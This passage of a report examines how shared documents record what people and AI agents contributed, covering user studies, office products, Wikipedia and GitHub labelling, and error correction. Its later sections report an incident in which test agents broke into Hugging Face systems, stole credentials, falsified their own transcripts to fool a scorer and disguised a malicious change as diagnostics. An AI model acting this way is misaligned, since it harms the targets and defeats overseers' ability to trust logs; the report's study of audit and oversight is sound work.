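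| Share of wrong suggestions dismissed | 23.4% | 43.5% |

Verification reduced the number of accepted errors by about a quarter. The paper's introduction puts the reduction at 44 percent, but that figure appears to be the share of errors that people dismissed. Even with a warning and ready-made searches, people accepted more than half of the errors. The paper lists the session without warnings first. If participants did the tasks in that order, practice could explain some of the improvement.

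Participants then had five minutes to audit an email that they or another participant had edited. When an email had been through both stages, people dismissed or flagged 73 percent of the errors, more than three times the share with neither stage. Each check took 44 seconds on average, so a report with 100 AI-written claims would take more than an hour to audit. Checking a claim about a pilot scheme is probably harder than checking whether a tourist attraction exists.

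The planted errors made mistakes more common than usual, but people also accepted errors when nobody had planted any. In a separate study, 52 people customized similar emails with versions of InkSync without warnings or an audit view. Major factual errors appeared in 14.8 percent of emails when participants could chat with the AI and in 6 percent when they couldn't. Laban and colleagues treat these figures as minimums because they relied partly on software to find errors.

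InkSync's record seems to help because it shows people which sentences to check. Without it, somebody auditing a finished email would have to check every sentence, including those the author wrote. The record can only show this if it distinguishes AI text from human text, which becomes harder as people reword each other's sentences.

### Shared agents in a team's document

The HaLLMark and InkSync studies gave each writer a private AI assistant. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, 30 people in 14 teams spent a week on writing projects in an editor where everyone could see and use the same agents.

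Users created agents by filling in a profile with details such as a role, expertise and skills, or by starting from a preset such as "reviewer" or "English teacher". They could then give an agent a task and run it with a button, or have it run automatically, for example when somebody saved the document. The agents could comment on the text but not change it, because earlier research had found that co-writers can take an edit to their text as criticism. The editor also logged each agent's past tasks, including which passages the agent had selected and when and why it had commented.

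Interviews and usage logs showed that teams fitted the agents into their existing habits for deciding who writes what and who has the final say, rather than treating them as team members. Anyone could edit any profile, but people regarded a profile as its creator's territory, while they saw the finished agent and its comments as belonging to the whole team. Some teams preferred a single general-purpose agent because it seemed efficient. Others thought several specialised agents would give a wider range of views and save prompting later.

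This suggests that permissions alone don't show whom a team will hold responsible. If Ben runs an agent that Ana set up and it gives bad advice, the team may expect Ana to fix the agent's profile and Ben to take responsibility for using the advice.

If agents can only comment, a person has to copy or rewrite any suggestion the team wants to use, so the document's history may show that person as the source of the agent's idea. A link from the edit to the comment would show where the idea came from.

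The study had about two people per team, so it provides little evidence about larger groups, where people may not know who created an agent or why. It also lasted only a week, which is too short to show whether anyone would consult the agents' logs months later.

### When the history doesn't settle who deserves credit

People can disagree with what an accurate history seems to imply. Sahni and colleagues studied this with Roop, an image editor that records the AI's suggestions, the user's replies and the options the user previewed for each part of a picture. A heat map shows which parts involved the most back-and-forth.

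Twenty people edited images with an AI, both by choosing the changes themselves and by responding to its suggestions. They marked on the image what they and the AI had each contributed before seeing the heat map and the history behind it. Fourteen of the 20 rated their own contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. Participants generally credited themselves with directing the changes and the AI with deciding the visual details.

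Seeing the history helped participants remember things they had forgotten, but didn't always change whom they credited. One reason is that the same sequence of requests and rejections can have different meanings. Somebody who rejects four skies may be steering the AI towards a sunset they already had in mind, or may have no plan and be waiting for a good idea. An early AI suggestion could also influence an edit the user later started on their own, which the log would record as the user's.

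Some of the disagreement was about the heat map's scoring. For example, Roop automatically gave its highest score to any edit the user started with a brush. Sahni and colleagues present the heat map as a way to get people talking about their contributions, not as a measure of who deserves credit.

The results may not carry over to writing, where personal style offers clues that many image edits lack. But a document's history has the same gap. It could show that Ben rejected three of his agent's explanations for the fading gain and accepted the fourth, but not whether he already knew what he wanted to say. A workspace should therefore let Ben add a note explaining his choice, and should not turn the log into a score such as "70 percent Ben".

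### Traces for outside readers

Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2026) designed DraftMarks for readers who weren't involved in the writing and so can't add their own memories to the record. The tool marks the finished text with traces of how it was written. These traces are skeuomorphic, meaning they imitate marks on a physical object, and show, for example, where a writer prompted the AI once and where they did so repeatedly. According to Xiao, DraftMarks saves successive states of the editor, and readers can trace the origin of individual phrases.

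The traces may also affect writers. In a Georgia Tech news release, Adam Coscia, one of the tool's designers, said he was surprised by how much he cared about his intentions once he could see how AI had affected his tone. One designer's reaction to his own writing can't show whether the traces help other readers judge a text more accurately.

In *HUMANLY*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer readers a signed certificate of the writing process. They argue that software can't reliably infer this process from the finished text. A draft written by a person and polished by AI may look much like one written by AI and polished by a person, though a teacher might allow only the first.

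Humanly works as follows:

1. A teacher, conference chair or other organizer sets the rules for a task, such as time limits and whether writers may use AI for chat, for polishing, for both or not at all.
2. The writer works in Humanly's editor, which logs typing, pasting, use of the built-in AI assistant, and each time the writer leaves the workspace or returns to it.
3. Humanly issues a certificate with the rules, the log, a replay of the session and statistics on typed, pasted and AI-assisted text. A digital signature reveals whether anybody has changed the protected parts of the certificate.

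Zhu and colleagues surveyed separate groups of 30 people in the roles of organizer, writer and verifier (the person who inspects the certificate). On a scale from 1 to 5, verifiers gave the system 4.34 for usability and 4.36 for fairness and trust in the evidence. Writers gave it 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety about being recorded. The survey measured opinions about the system and did not test whether verifiers could tell a writer who followed the rules from one who broke them.

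A separate test examined whether software could detect writers who break the rules by letting an agent operate the keyboard. The researchers collected writing sessions from people and from OpenAI's Codex, and trained software to tell them apart by typing rhythm and editing behaviour. They report that it can, and they set its threshold cautiously to avoid accusing honest writers.

If somebody reads a chatbot's answer on their phone and retypes it, even a perfect detector would classify the typing as human. The log might record a pause, but not where the words came from. The certificate is therefore good evidence of what happened in the editor, but much weaker evidence of where the ideas came from.

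### Stigma and surveillance

Several of these studies found that records of AI use can make writers uncomfortable. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Plotania* that clearly attributing text to AI made writers more aware of AI's contributions, but also made them anxious about their identity and led them to use AI less. Two of the 13 writers who tried HaLLMark thought it might make some people nervous about seeming to overuse AI. Another worried that readers would nitpick, and a fourth was willing to share the timeline but not the percentages, fearing that readers would reduce the story to a number.

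Using less AI can suit writers who want to do more of the work themselves, but it is a loss if they give up useful help because they expect others to think less of them. Displaying the record prominently may also lead some writers to use a chatbot outside the workspace and paste in the result, which would make the record less complete.

Surveillance is a related concern. Some of the people who tested Humanly as writers were uneasy about such detailed recording. Hoque and colleagues warn that publishers could use a tool like HaLLMark to police writers. Turnitin, which many schools use to check students' work, has drawn the same criticism.

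HaLLMark lets writers change or remove its labels, which gives them control but leaves a sceptical publisher with little reason to rely on the record. Writers can't quietly edit Humanly's certificate, which makes it more convincing but also more intrusive.

A shared workspace can avoid some of this conflict because its main purpose is to trace agents. It can log everything an agent reads, receives and writes without logging how fast Ana types or how often she switches windows. It does need to log her requests to the agent, since they explain its edits. Team members could see those requests, while outside readers see only the sources and the final changes.

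### What the studies measured

The studies tested different outcomes, and only some compared people who had a record with people who did not:

| Outcome | How researchers measured it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Correct answers about the source of ideas and sentences (Zindulka and colleagues) | With and without AI; nobody had a record |
| Ownership | Comfort with publishing under one's own name (HaLLMark) | The same writers with and without the tool |
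| Credit | Judgements of one's own and the AI's contributions (Roop) | The same people before and after seeing the history |
| Trust | Agreement with survey statements (Humanly) | None |
| Error detection | Planted errors dismissed or flagged (InkSync) | With and without warnings, search queries and an audit |

A good result on one outcome is weak evidence of a good result on the others. HaLLMark's writers felt more ownership, but people can feel that a text is theirs and still overlook a wrong figure in it. Humanly's verifiers trusted the certificate, but they could trust it just as much when it led them to the wrong conclusion. Only the InkSync study measured error detection, the outcome that matters most for the pilot report.

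None of these experiments tested whether people can find and repair an agent's error in a long shared history. InkSync's audit comes closest, since some participants checked text that somebody else had edited. But the text was a short email from a single session, participants knew which passages to check, and they only had to label the errors. Reactant's users traced real passages over several months, but the study had no comparison group.

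Finding the error in the pilot report would be much harder. Ana might have to search hundreds of edits by several people and agents to learn that Ben's agent had read the wrong row of the memo. She would then have to correct every copy of the figure while keeping everyone else's later changes. Researchers could plant such an error, give some participants the full record and others an ordinary version history, and measure how many people in each group found the cause, how long they took, and how many copies of the wrong figure they missed.

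## What deployed workspaces record

A team with a wrong figure in its report probably hasn't installed a research tool such as Reactant or InkSync, so it has to rely on whatever its ordinary office software recorded. By late 2026 several large companies were selling or testing workspaces in which people and an AI assistant change the same page:

- **ChatGPT Space** is a shared area of ChatGPT for files and for Pages, documents that people and ChatGPT can both edit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced it on 29 September.
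- **Gemini in Google Docs** is Google's assistant working inside its word processor.
- **Copilot Pages** are editable pages that people can create from an answer by Copilot, Microsoft's assistant.
- **Quick Docs** is part of AWS Quick, a workplace assistant from Amazon's cloud division. The preview starts in December 2026 for customers whom Amazon accepts.

The table compares the workspaces on the same questions. "Not documented" means that the announcements, help pages and press reports named in this comparison don't mention a feature, which the product may still have.

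| Question | ChatGPT Pages | Gemini in Google Docs | Copilot Pages | Quick Docs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have its own name in the history? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Each change shows who made it, but the form of an agent's name is not documented |
| Is its principal shown? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Are edits applied or suggested? | Applied, on request or automatically | Suggested, and a person approves each one | Not documented | Suggested, as tracked changes |
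| Can a version be restored? | Not documented | Yes, with Google Docs' own version history | Yes | Not documented |
| Are sources tied to passages? | Not documented | Replies to comments can link to a file | Not documented | Each change shows where its information came from |
| Can two conflicting claims stand? | In comments | In comments | Not documented | In comments |
| Are observational limits shown? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

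The gaps for ChatGPT are the least certain, because OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, lists separate articles on getting started with Space and on its sharing and data controls, which may fill some of them.

### Sources in Quick Docs

Quick Docs has the fullest record, judging by published descriptions. According to AWS's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Amazon Quicksight Updates & Release Notes* (2026), each change shows who made it and where the information came from. Menow, a French technology site, describes agents that comment on a passage, reply to feedback and propose tracked changes. If Ana and Ben wrote the pilot report in Quick Docs, Ana should be able to see that the change from 18 to 11 percent drew on the memo.

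That attaches the source to a change, and the claim may outlast the change. If Ana later rewrites the sentence, her edit is a new change with a new author, and the announcement doesn't explain whether the memo stays attached to the number. It also doesn't explain whether the agent wrote from the source or found it afterwards. People who use the preview could answer these questions, but almost nobody has used it yet.

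AWS also plans for data changes to trigger suggestions in documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Menow points out that when a sales figure changes, the total and the sentence that comments on it may both need correcting.

Amazon keeps part of its record outside the document. Since October, Quick has had "smart approvals", in which a second model compares an agent's proposed action with the user's request. It approves routine actions and refers others to the user, including deletions, payments, changes to permissions and anything that goes beyond the request. If the review fails or times out, the user decides. CloudTrail, AWS's account activity log, records each review. The log is for administrators, so Ana would probably have to ask one of them to look. AWS's examples are emails, records and tickets, and the announcement doesn't mention edits to a shared document.

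A related feature, Quick Research, writes reports and creates a new version each time somebody asks for an update. Users can compare versions and go back to an earlier one, according to AWS's *Research versions*. In its announcement of Quick Docs, AWS doesn't promise either ability for documents, where they matter more because several people will be editing at once.

### Comments in Google Docs and versions in Copilot Pages

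Gemini in Google Docs comes closest to providing a list of open disputes. Digital Trends reports that since July 2026 Gemini has been able to gather comments from across a document, group them by reviewer or theme, and find threads that never reached a conclusion. It can also draft replies, link a relevant file, suggest revisions and leave comments. A person must approve every suggested change.

If Ana had commented "this leaves out the fall-off after June", Gemini could remind the editor of her comment weeks later. But the comment is attached to a passage and has no status such as "contested". Once somebody resolves the thread, a reader of the finished page sees only the figure that was kept. The tool also works only for people who can edit the document, so a reviewer who can comment but not edit has to check by hand what happened to an objection.

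When Ben accepts Gemini's suggestion, the version history could name Gemini, Ben or both. Digital Trends doesn't report which. A history that named only Ben would wrongly suggest that he chose the words, when he only approved them.

Microsoft's documentation focuses on recovery. *View or restore previous versions of Microsoft 365 Copilot Pages* (Omu, 2025) explains that people can browse and restore earlier versions of a page after editing it by hand, with Copilot or with colleagues. Microsoft's support site gives the same advice for deleted or overwritten content. Neither source explains whether the version history distinguishes Copilot's edits from those of the person using it.

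Restoring a whole version also removes anything colleagues have added since, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Omu suggests copying a section from the old version into the current page instead. Ana could then recover one paragraph without undoing Ben's afternoon of work, though the history might list her as the author of text she had only pasted back.

Microsoft Word has had tracked changes for decades, and it offers version history for files stored in Microsoft's cloud. Neither feature distinguishes a person's edits from those an AI assistant makes through that person's account, unless Word also records that the assistant made them.

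### A common page and private assistants

In ChatGPT Space, team members share a page but have separate assistants. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Spaces to help humans and agents work together* reports that each user has their own ChatGPT and, where available, their own dot, an agent that keeps working between conversations. Mint's *AI Tool of the Week* describes collaborators typing "@ChatGPT" on the page to ask for a change, with each request going to the assistant of the person who typed it.

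OpenAI states that sharing a Page does not give others access to a person's private chats or memory. This default is sensible because Ben's chats may cover his salary or a colleague's illness, but it leaves collaborators with a sentence and not the discussion that led to it.

Suppose Ben's ChatGPT can read the memo through a connected app. Ben asks it for the full-year figure, argues with it about which row to use, and has it write "11 percent" on the page. Ana can read the new number but not the argument about the row, which is where the mistake would be. If the page links to the memo, she may not be able to open it, because a link to a document in another service does not give her permission to read it, as KultureGeek points out.

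Ana might then ask her own ChatGPT where the 11 came from, but it doesn't have Ben's conversation either. Unless the page or its history records the source, the assistant can only search the files Ana can open for a match. It might find an old slide with the same number and offer that as the origin, giving Ana a plausible citation that had nothing to do with Ben's edit.

A shared page can also expose private information. KultureGeek notes that information from a person's private memory becomes readable to everyone once it appears on the page, and the same goes for a passage or summary that ChatGPT copies from a restricted document. Ana would then see the restricted information but not the file it came from, so she couldn't check it or know that she shouldn't pass it on.

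A record of who could see the page would have to include more than its list of invitations. People can also have access through a space or a parent page, so removing someone's direct invitation may not end their access.

As a compromise, the workspace could attach to each edit the request that produced it, the files the agent opened and any it couldn't, and keep the rest of the conversation private. Some requests would still embarrass people. Ben might not want Ana to read "make her section less defensive". The workspace could let him withhold the wording, as long as the record still showed that he had made a request and which files the agent used.

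OpenAI already shows some of this detail to the user who requested the work. In October, GPT-6 Pro, a setting for harder tasks, gained the ability to run several agents at once, and users can open each completed task to see what the agent did. At least for these tasks, this information appears in the user's conversation rather than on a page the team shares.

### Pages that update themselves

Some edits to a shared page are made without an immediate request. When OpenAI introduced Space, its chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated a page with instructions to check a team channel and add the findings, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT just got a workplace and Microsoft should probably pay attention*. TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs* includes OpenAI's example of a project plan that reflects decisions made in Slack.

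Ben might set up such a page in October and go on leave in November. A colleague then writes in the channel, half joking, that "we may as well call it 20 percent", and the page changes to 20. Ben is the principal, but he made no request that day and may not know about the edit. To trace it, Ana would need the message that triggered the update, the standing instruction, its author's name and the time of the edit.

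She would also need to know when the page last checked its sources successfully. The agent can consult only what the connected services' permissions allow, so an expired permission could stop the updates. Unless the page displays the failure, she couldn't tell whether it had missed three weeks of messages or nothing had happened in that time.

OpenAI's meetings plugin, in beta, takes notes on what people say and saves a personalized summary in Space. It deletes the audio once the notes are ready. This protects the speakers, but it also makes the notes the earliest surviving source. If they record 11 percent when the speaker said 7, Ana can trace the error to the notes but can't check them against the audio. Because the summaries are personalized, she and Ben could also leave the same meeting with different accounts of it.

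### Named bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has let people and software edit the same pages for more than twenty years. Every saved edit creates a public revision that records the account name, the time and usually a short summary. Anyone can compare two revisions or restore an old one.

Under the English Wikipedia's bot policy, a program that edits without a person checking each change normally needs an account of its own, separate from its operator's. The process is roughly as follows:

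1. The operator describes the task and applies to the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers who review such requests.
2. The group usually allows a trial with a limited number of edits, which anyone can inspect.
3. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot for that task, and the account receives a flag that marks its edits in lists of recent changes.
4. The operator remains responsible for the edits, and administrators can block the bot's account if it malfunctions.

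Readers can therefore use the public record to answer both identity questions in the table. They can tell that a bot made an edit and find out who runs it. An administrator can also stop the bot without preventing its operator from editing.

The flag also lets editors hide bot edits from the lists they use to watch for changes, so that thousands of formatting fixes don't bury the edits that need a person's attention. This is reasonable for a program that repairs dates, but it would be a poor way to handle edits from an agent that can rewrite an argument.

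Approval also works best for narrow tasks. After watching a program fix 50 broken links, volunteers can predict the next 50 fairly well. A trial of a general-purpose agent on film articles is a much weaker guide to how it would edit an article on a medicine. Volunteers could approve such an agent for one kind of edit at a time, but somebody would then have to check that it made only approved kinds of edits.

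Wikipedia also handles sources and disagreement better than the office products do. Editors attach footnotes to particular sentences. They can add "citation needed" where there is no source, or "failed verification" where somebody checked the source and couldn't find the claim. The second tag is close to the "relation" field of a claim record. Under the neutrality policy, editors should describe significant competing views, with attribution and in proportion to their support in reliable sources, so an article can include competing claims. Wikidata's ranks store a similar judgement as data, while most of the reasoning on Wikipedia is on a discussion page that few readers open.

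All of this takes a lot of volunteer labour. A company with six people working on a report has no approvals group, so it would have to get similar results from its software's default settings.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

The English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on AI writing in steps. In August 2025 it let administrators skip the usual week of discussion before deleting pages that showed clear signs of unreviewed AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. In November 2025 editors adopted a short guideline against using language models to generate articles from scratch. In March 2026 they widened it to prohibit using the models to generate or rewrite any article content.

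The March rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, and may use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. In both cases a person has to check the result. Other language editions make their own rules.

The bot policy also covers agents that edit unattended, so they need approval. Because the guideline forbids most generated text, they seem unlikely to get approval for much article writing, which leaves the maintenance work that bots already did.

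A ban gives readers less information than a label would. The revision history has no compulsory field for AI use, so text that somebody pastes from a chatbot appears under their name, like anything else they add. Disclosing AI use now means admitting to breaking the rules, which is a strong reason to keep quiet. Enforcement depends on other editors noticing, and under the guideline, writing style alone is not enough to justify sanctions, because some people write the way language models do. Editors have to check whether the references exist and support the text, as they would with any doubtful passage.

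A ban may still be the right choice for an encyclopedia open to everyone. A page takes seconds to generate but can take an hour to check, and Wikipedia can't charge anyone for that time. Ana and Ben know each other and share a manager, so they can ask for disclosure instead and expect to get it.

### Labels on GitHub

GitHub, the largest site for hosting Git repositories, clearly labels commits made by its Copilot coding agent. It lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and the commit message links to the log of the agent's session. If the repository requires an approving review before merging, that approval must come from someone other than the person who assigned the task.

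Other agents leave less reliable records of their authorship. By default, Claude Code adds a line to commit messages naming Claude as co-author, but users can switch this off. Codex has often worked under its user's account on a branch whose name begins with "codex". A branch name isn't part of a commit, so anyone who later checks a line's history in Git may find only the user's name. The Agent Trace format would record which ranges of lines came from an agent, if the tools supported it.

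Researchers who count agents' work depend on these marks. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests from five agents. Codex accounted for 411,621 and Claude Code for only 1,509. Codex may well have opened more, but a gap that large probably also reflects how easily the researchers could recognize each agent. If a developer has Claude Code write a change and then opens the pull request personally, without the co-author line, the developer appears to have worked alone.

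Voluntary labels seem to have been rare before agents added their own. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) started from more than 250,000 repositories and found explicit mentions of AI-generated content in only 156 of them, 1,292 mentions in all. *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues) used a classifier to estimate that AI wrote around 30 percent of the Python functions that US developers committed at the end of 2024. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the samples differ and classifiers make mistakes, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most AI-written code at that time carried no label.

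Automatic labels have made agents easier to detect. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 129,134 projects for traces such as co-author lines and estimated that between 15.85 and 22.60 percent had adopted coding agents. This method would miss any project whose developers removed every trace.

Software might recover some missing labels. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), Ghaleb trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests to tell five agents apart by features of their commit messages and code. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false identifications, was 97.2 percent. But every pull request came from an agent, so the test didn't measure how well the method separates agents from people, as a team with an unlabelled commit would need it to do.

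These studies don't give the share of agent-written commits that are labeled, because calculating it requires a complete list of agent-written commits. The companies that run the agents are better placed to calculate it. OpenAI, for example, could compare the changes Codex produced with the commits that reached public repositories, and publish the share of those changes that readers can still identify as agent-written.

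### Availability and use

A product's documentation shows what it records or claims to record, and traces like those on GitHub give a rough idea of adoption. For the office products, even adoption is unclear. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users* reports that OpenAI extended Space to its $20-a-month plan in November, which let more people use it. That doesn't show how many share a page with a colleague, especially since the colleague also needs a paid account with Space. Amazon turned on smart approvals for all users by default, so the number of people who have the feature doesn't show how many wanted it.

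Usage data would be more informative but easy to misread. A team that opens the version history every day may be checking each other's work carefully, or it may be working from a draft that keeps breaking. Teams that apply for the Quick Docs preview may also be more careful than most, so a low error rate among them wouldn't show that displaying sources had helped. Amazon could test whether it helps by displaying sources to a randomly chosen half of the accepted teams and counting the wrong figures that each half corrected before publishing.

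Wikipedia's public history lets researchers measure how quickly editors reverse a bad edit and see which tools they used to find it. Researchers can't isolate the effect of the history itself, because there is no comparable Wikipedia without one.

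## Using the record to oversee and correct agents

By March, the pilot report has been circulating for two months, and its figure of 11 percent is wrong. Ben's agent copied the memo's figure for paper applications instead of the 14 percent cut for all applications, which is one row above.

Ana can correct this in seven steps. The steps assume a workspace that keeps all five records and an activity log. None of the office products compared earlier is documented as keeping all of these.

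1. Ana notices the figure. She filters the change history for numbers that agents changed and sees from the claim record that no person has checked this one. Without those records, she would have no reason to look at this number before any other, and might first hear of the mistake from a client.
2. She finds the edit in the change history. The report has 500 revisions. If the 11 has stayed in place since it first appeared, a program can open the middle revision, see which half contains the change and repeat, which takes at most nine checks. Without stored revisions, she would have to ask colleagues what they remember.
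3. She identifies the agent and its principal. The identity record names Ben's agent, Ben, the model and the request. She also lists the agent's other edits from that run, since it may have misread other rows. If the agent had used Ben's account, she would have to check everything Ben did that week.
4. She inspects the source. The claim record identifies the row and the version of the memo, so she can see that the agent misread a correct memo. Without it, she couldn't rule out that the memo had been wrong at the time and that somebody had since fixed it. In that case, she would need to check every claim based on the memo, whoever wrote it.
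5. She lists the passages that depend on the figure by following the lineage links forward. A text search for "11 percent" would find a slide that copied the number, but not a budget that used it in a calculation.
6. She corrects each passage in a new revision. The change history lets the workspace check that she started from the current text. Without that check, she could overwrite a colleague's work while fixing the agent's.
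7. She leaves a note in the claim record, marking the 11 as mistaken and explaining why. Without it, the next agent to read the memo could copy the same row, or find an old slide and "correct" the 14 back to 11.

Later agents need to see the note with the passage, because an agent editing the summary may never open a discussion page. The note could read: "14 percent is for all applications. The memo's 11 percent is for paper applications only. Checked by Ana, 9 March." Ana's signature and the link to the memo matter because agents may act on a note that is wrong. In tests by Mao and colleagues, agents often damaged correct work because a project file wrongly identified it as the cause of a problem.

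### Why reverting the edit isn't enough

If Ana simply reverted the agent's edit, the report would say "18 percent" again and everything based on the 11 would stay wrong:

| Passage | How it depends on the 11 | What reverting does | Proper correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the report | Contains it | Restores 18, which covers only January to June | Give both 14 and 18, with their periods |
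| Slide | Copied it | Nothing | Change to 14 |
| Budget | Used it to calculate a 4 percent cut for July to December | Nothing | Recalculate, which gives 10 percent |
| Later sentence saying the gain "mostly faded" | Draws a conclusion from the 4 | Nothing | Say that the gain fell by nearly half |
| Agents' shared memory | Summarizes the report | Nothing | Replace the entry and link to the old one |
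| PDF sent to a client | Copied it | Nothing | Send a correction |

A revert, even a selective undo, changes only one document, because each copy is separate text with its own history. Software could replace the number on the slide automatically, and could recalculate the budget if somebody had stored the formula. A person has to revise the sentence about the fading gain, because its meaning has changed as well as its number.

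Ana should also pause automatic updates and correct the passages closest to the source before those that draw on them. If a self-updating page takes its figures from the slide and she corrects the page first, the next update will bring back the 11.

Some effects lie outside the workspace. If a manager read "4 percent" and cancelled a contract, no edit will restore the contract. Ding and colleagues argue that such effects should remain traceable to the stored information that led to them. Ana could then at least tell the manager that the reason for the decision has changed. MAP-Graph similarly lowers the trust assigned to entries in a memory store when they derive from a revoked source.

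### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files through an internal software repository, and about 700 joined the attack. The repository had in effect become a shared workspace, and investigators later had to work out who had done what in it.

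Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They describe the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied on two sets of data:

- a copy of the main message board, with 1.2 million entries that they decoded into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files;
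- transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs, with the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

The board showed what agents had told each other, but the researchers had to find the same event in a transcript to learn who had written or read a message, and why. Account names were little help because many research workloads had shared a single credential for the repository until early July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On the board, agents used names they had chosen themselves. The METR team at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name.

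Because the team had two records of the same events, it could also measure how much was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew random messages from the board and looked for their authors in those transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on roughly 300 messages about the attack and could trace only a quarter of them. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

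METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The sample alone is slightly less conclusive, since one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true share just under 95 percent. But without this check, the investigators might have unknowingly based their account on a minority of the evidence.

Records also connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which draws on about 17,600 actions recovered from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used.

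### What the investigators couldn't establish

The records had several gaps, and METR could estimate the size of some of them:

| Gap | What METR did | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts had no times for individual actions | Estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time | The median error in a test was 12 seconds, but one estimate was about nine hours off |
| Resets of the agents' computing environments erased some activity | Estimated the loss at 3 to 4 percent | With other cut-off transcripts, the data cover a little over 90 percent of activity on the board |
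| Agents also communicated elsewhere | Searched the transcripts for other channels | These probably carried a small minority of messages |
| Agents may have altered the board | Looked for successful deletions and found none | Agents had gained administrator access by the day before OpenAI copied the board |
| Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts | Found at least 96 transcripts with clear cases, all small tests | More sophisticated falsification may have escaped notice |

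The resets affected the agents' memories as well as the logs. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

The two reports appear to disagree about the falsified transcripts. METR found recorded actions and outputs that differed from what had happened. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The graders and monitors may use different logs from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains this. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

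METR is fairly confident about the broad sequence of events and the extent of the agents' cooperation. It is less confident about the rest than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. It also can't explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so they can't show how the agents first learned to communicate this way. OpenAI traces the first message on an earlier board to 12 May.

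### More history than people can read

If an agent made 200 edits a day, a person checking each one at InkSync's average of 44 seconds would need almost two and a half hours a day. The Hugging Face investigators had far more to check, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had AI agents run twelve searches across all the transcripts, but didn't have time to read much of the final results for three of the topics, including how the agents organized their teams.

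One answer is to check a random sample. If a share e of an agent's edits are wrong, the probability that n random checks find no error is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 3 percent of an agent's edits are wrong, a check of 100 edits will find no errors about 5 percent of the time. A clean sample of 100 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 3 percent of the edits are wrong. It is weak evidence against rare disasters, because an agent that ruins one edit in 500 would pass the same test 82 percent of the time.

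A team should therefore check a random sample of edits as well as all the edits that could do the most harm. For the pilot report, the most harmful edits would include those that change numbers, delete caveats or alter claims that other documents rely on. The random sample is necessary because the team may misjudge which edits are risky, much as OpenAI's first search for signs of the intrusion missed most of the relevant agents.

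### Checking AI summaries of the history

Teams can also ask an AI to read the history for them. Hugging Face did this with its own logs, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI analysis, and says it couldn't otherwise have carried out such an investigation in the time available.

The AI analysts made mistakes that took the researchers some time to catch. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another analyst to review the case,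 it suggested the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no case of an analyst lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

Asking a second AI for its opinion is therefore a weak check. A better method is to test the summary against something already known. METR tested its time estimates by hiding known times and checking how closely its method recovered them. Its automated search also missed an agent that METR already knew had falsified its transcript, so the count of 96 was probably too low.

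Ana could check a summary of the pilot report's history the same way. She could look in it for a few edits she already knows about, then open some entries that it leaves out. Each statement in the summary should link to the revision it describes, so that she can check it in seconds.

### Logs the agent can change

An agent's account of its own work can be wrong by accident. The July agents also had a reason to falsify theirs, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Some edited or deleted log files in their computing environments. This did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a separate method.

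Keeping the log outside the agent's reach therefore stopped that kind of tampering, but it didn't stop agents from falsifying what the logger received. The system where an action takes effect should record it. When Ben's agent edits the pilot report, for example, the document server should log the text it received and saved, whatever the agent claims to have sent.

A second, independent log provides another check. If an edit appears in the server's log but not in the agent's, or the other way round, somebody should find out why. The agent should not have permission to change either log. The people who run the workspace could also regularly send a hash of the log to somebody outside it, so that anyone could detect later changes.

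### Errors that have already taken effect

A perfect record of the wrong figure does not stop a client from reading it. At OpenAI, some of the evidence was available before the intrusion but didn't lead people to stop the tests:

- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
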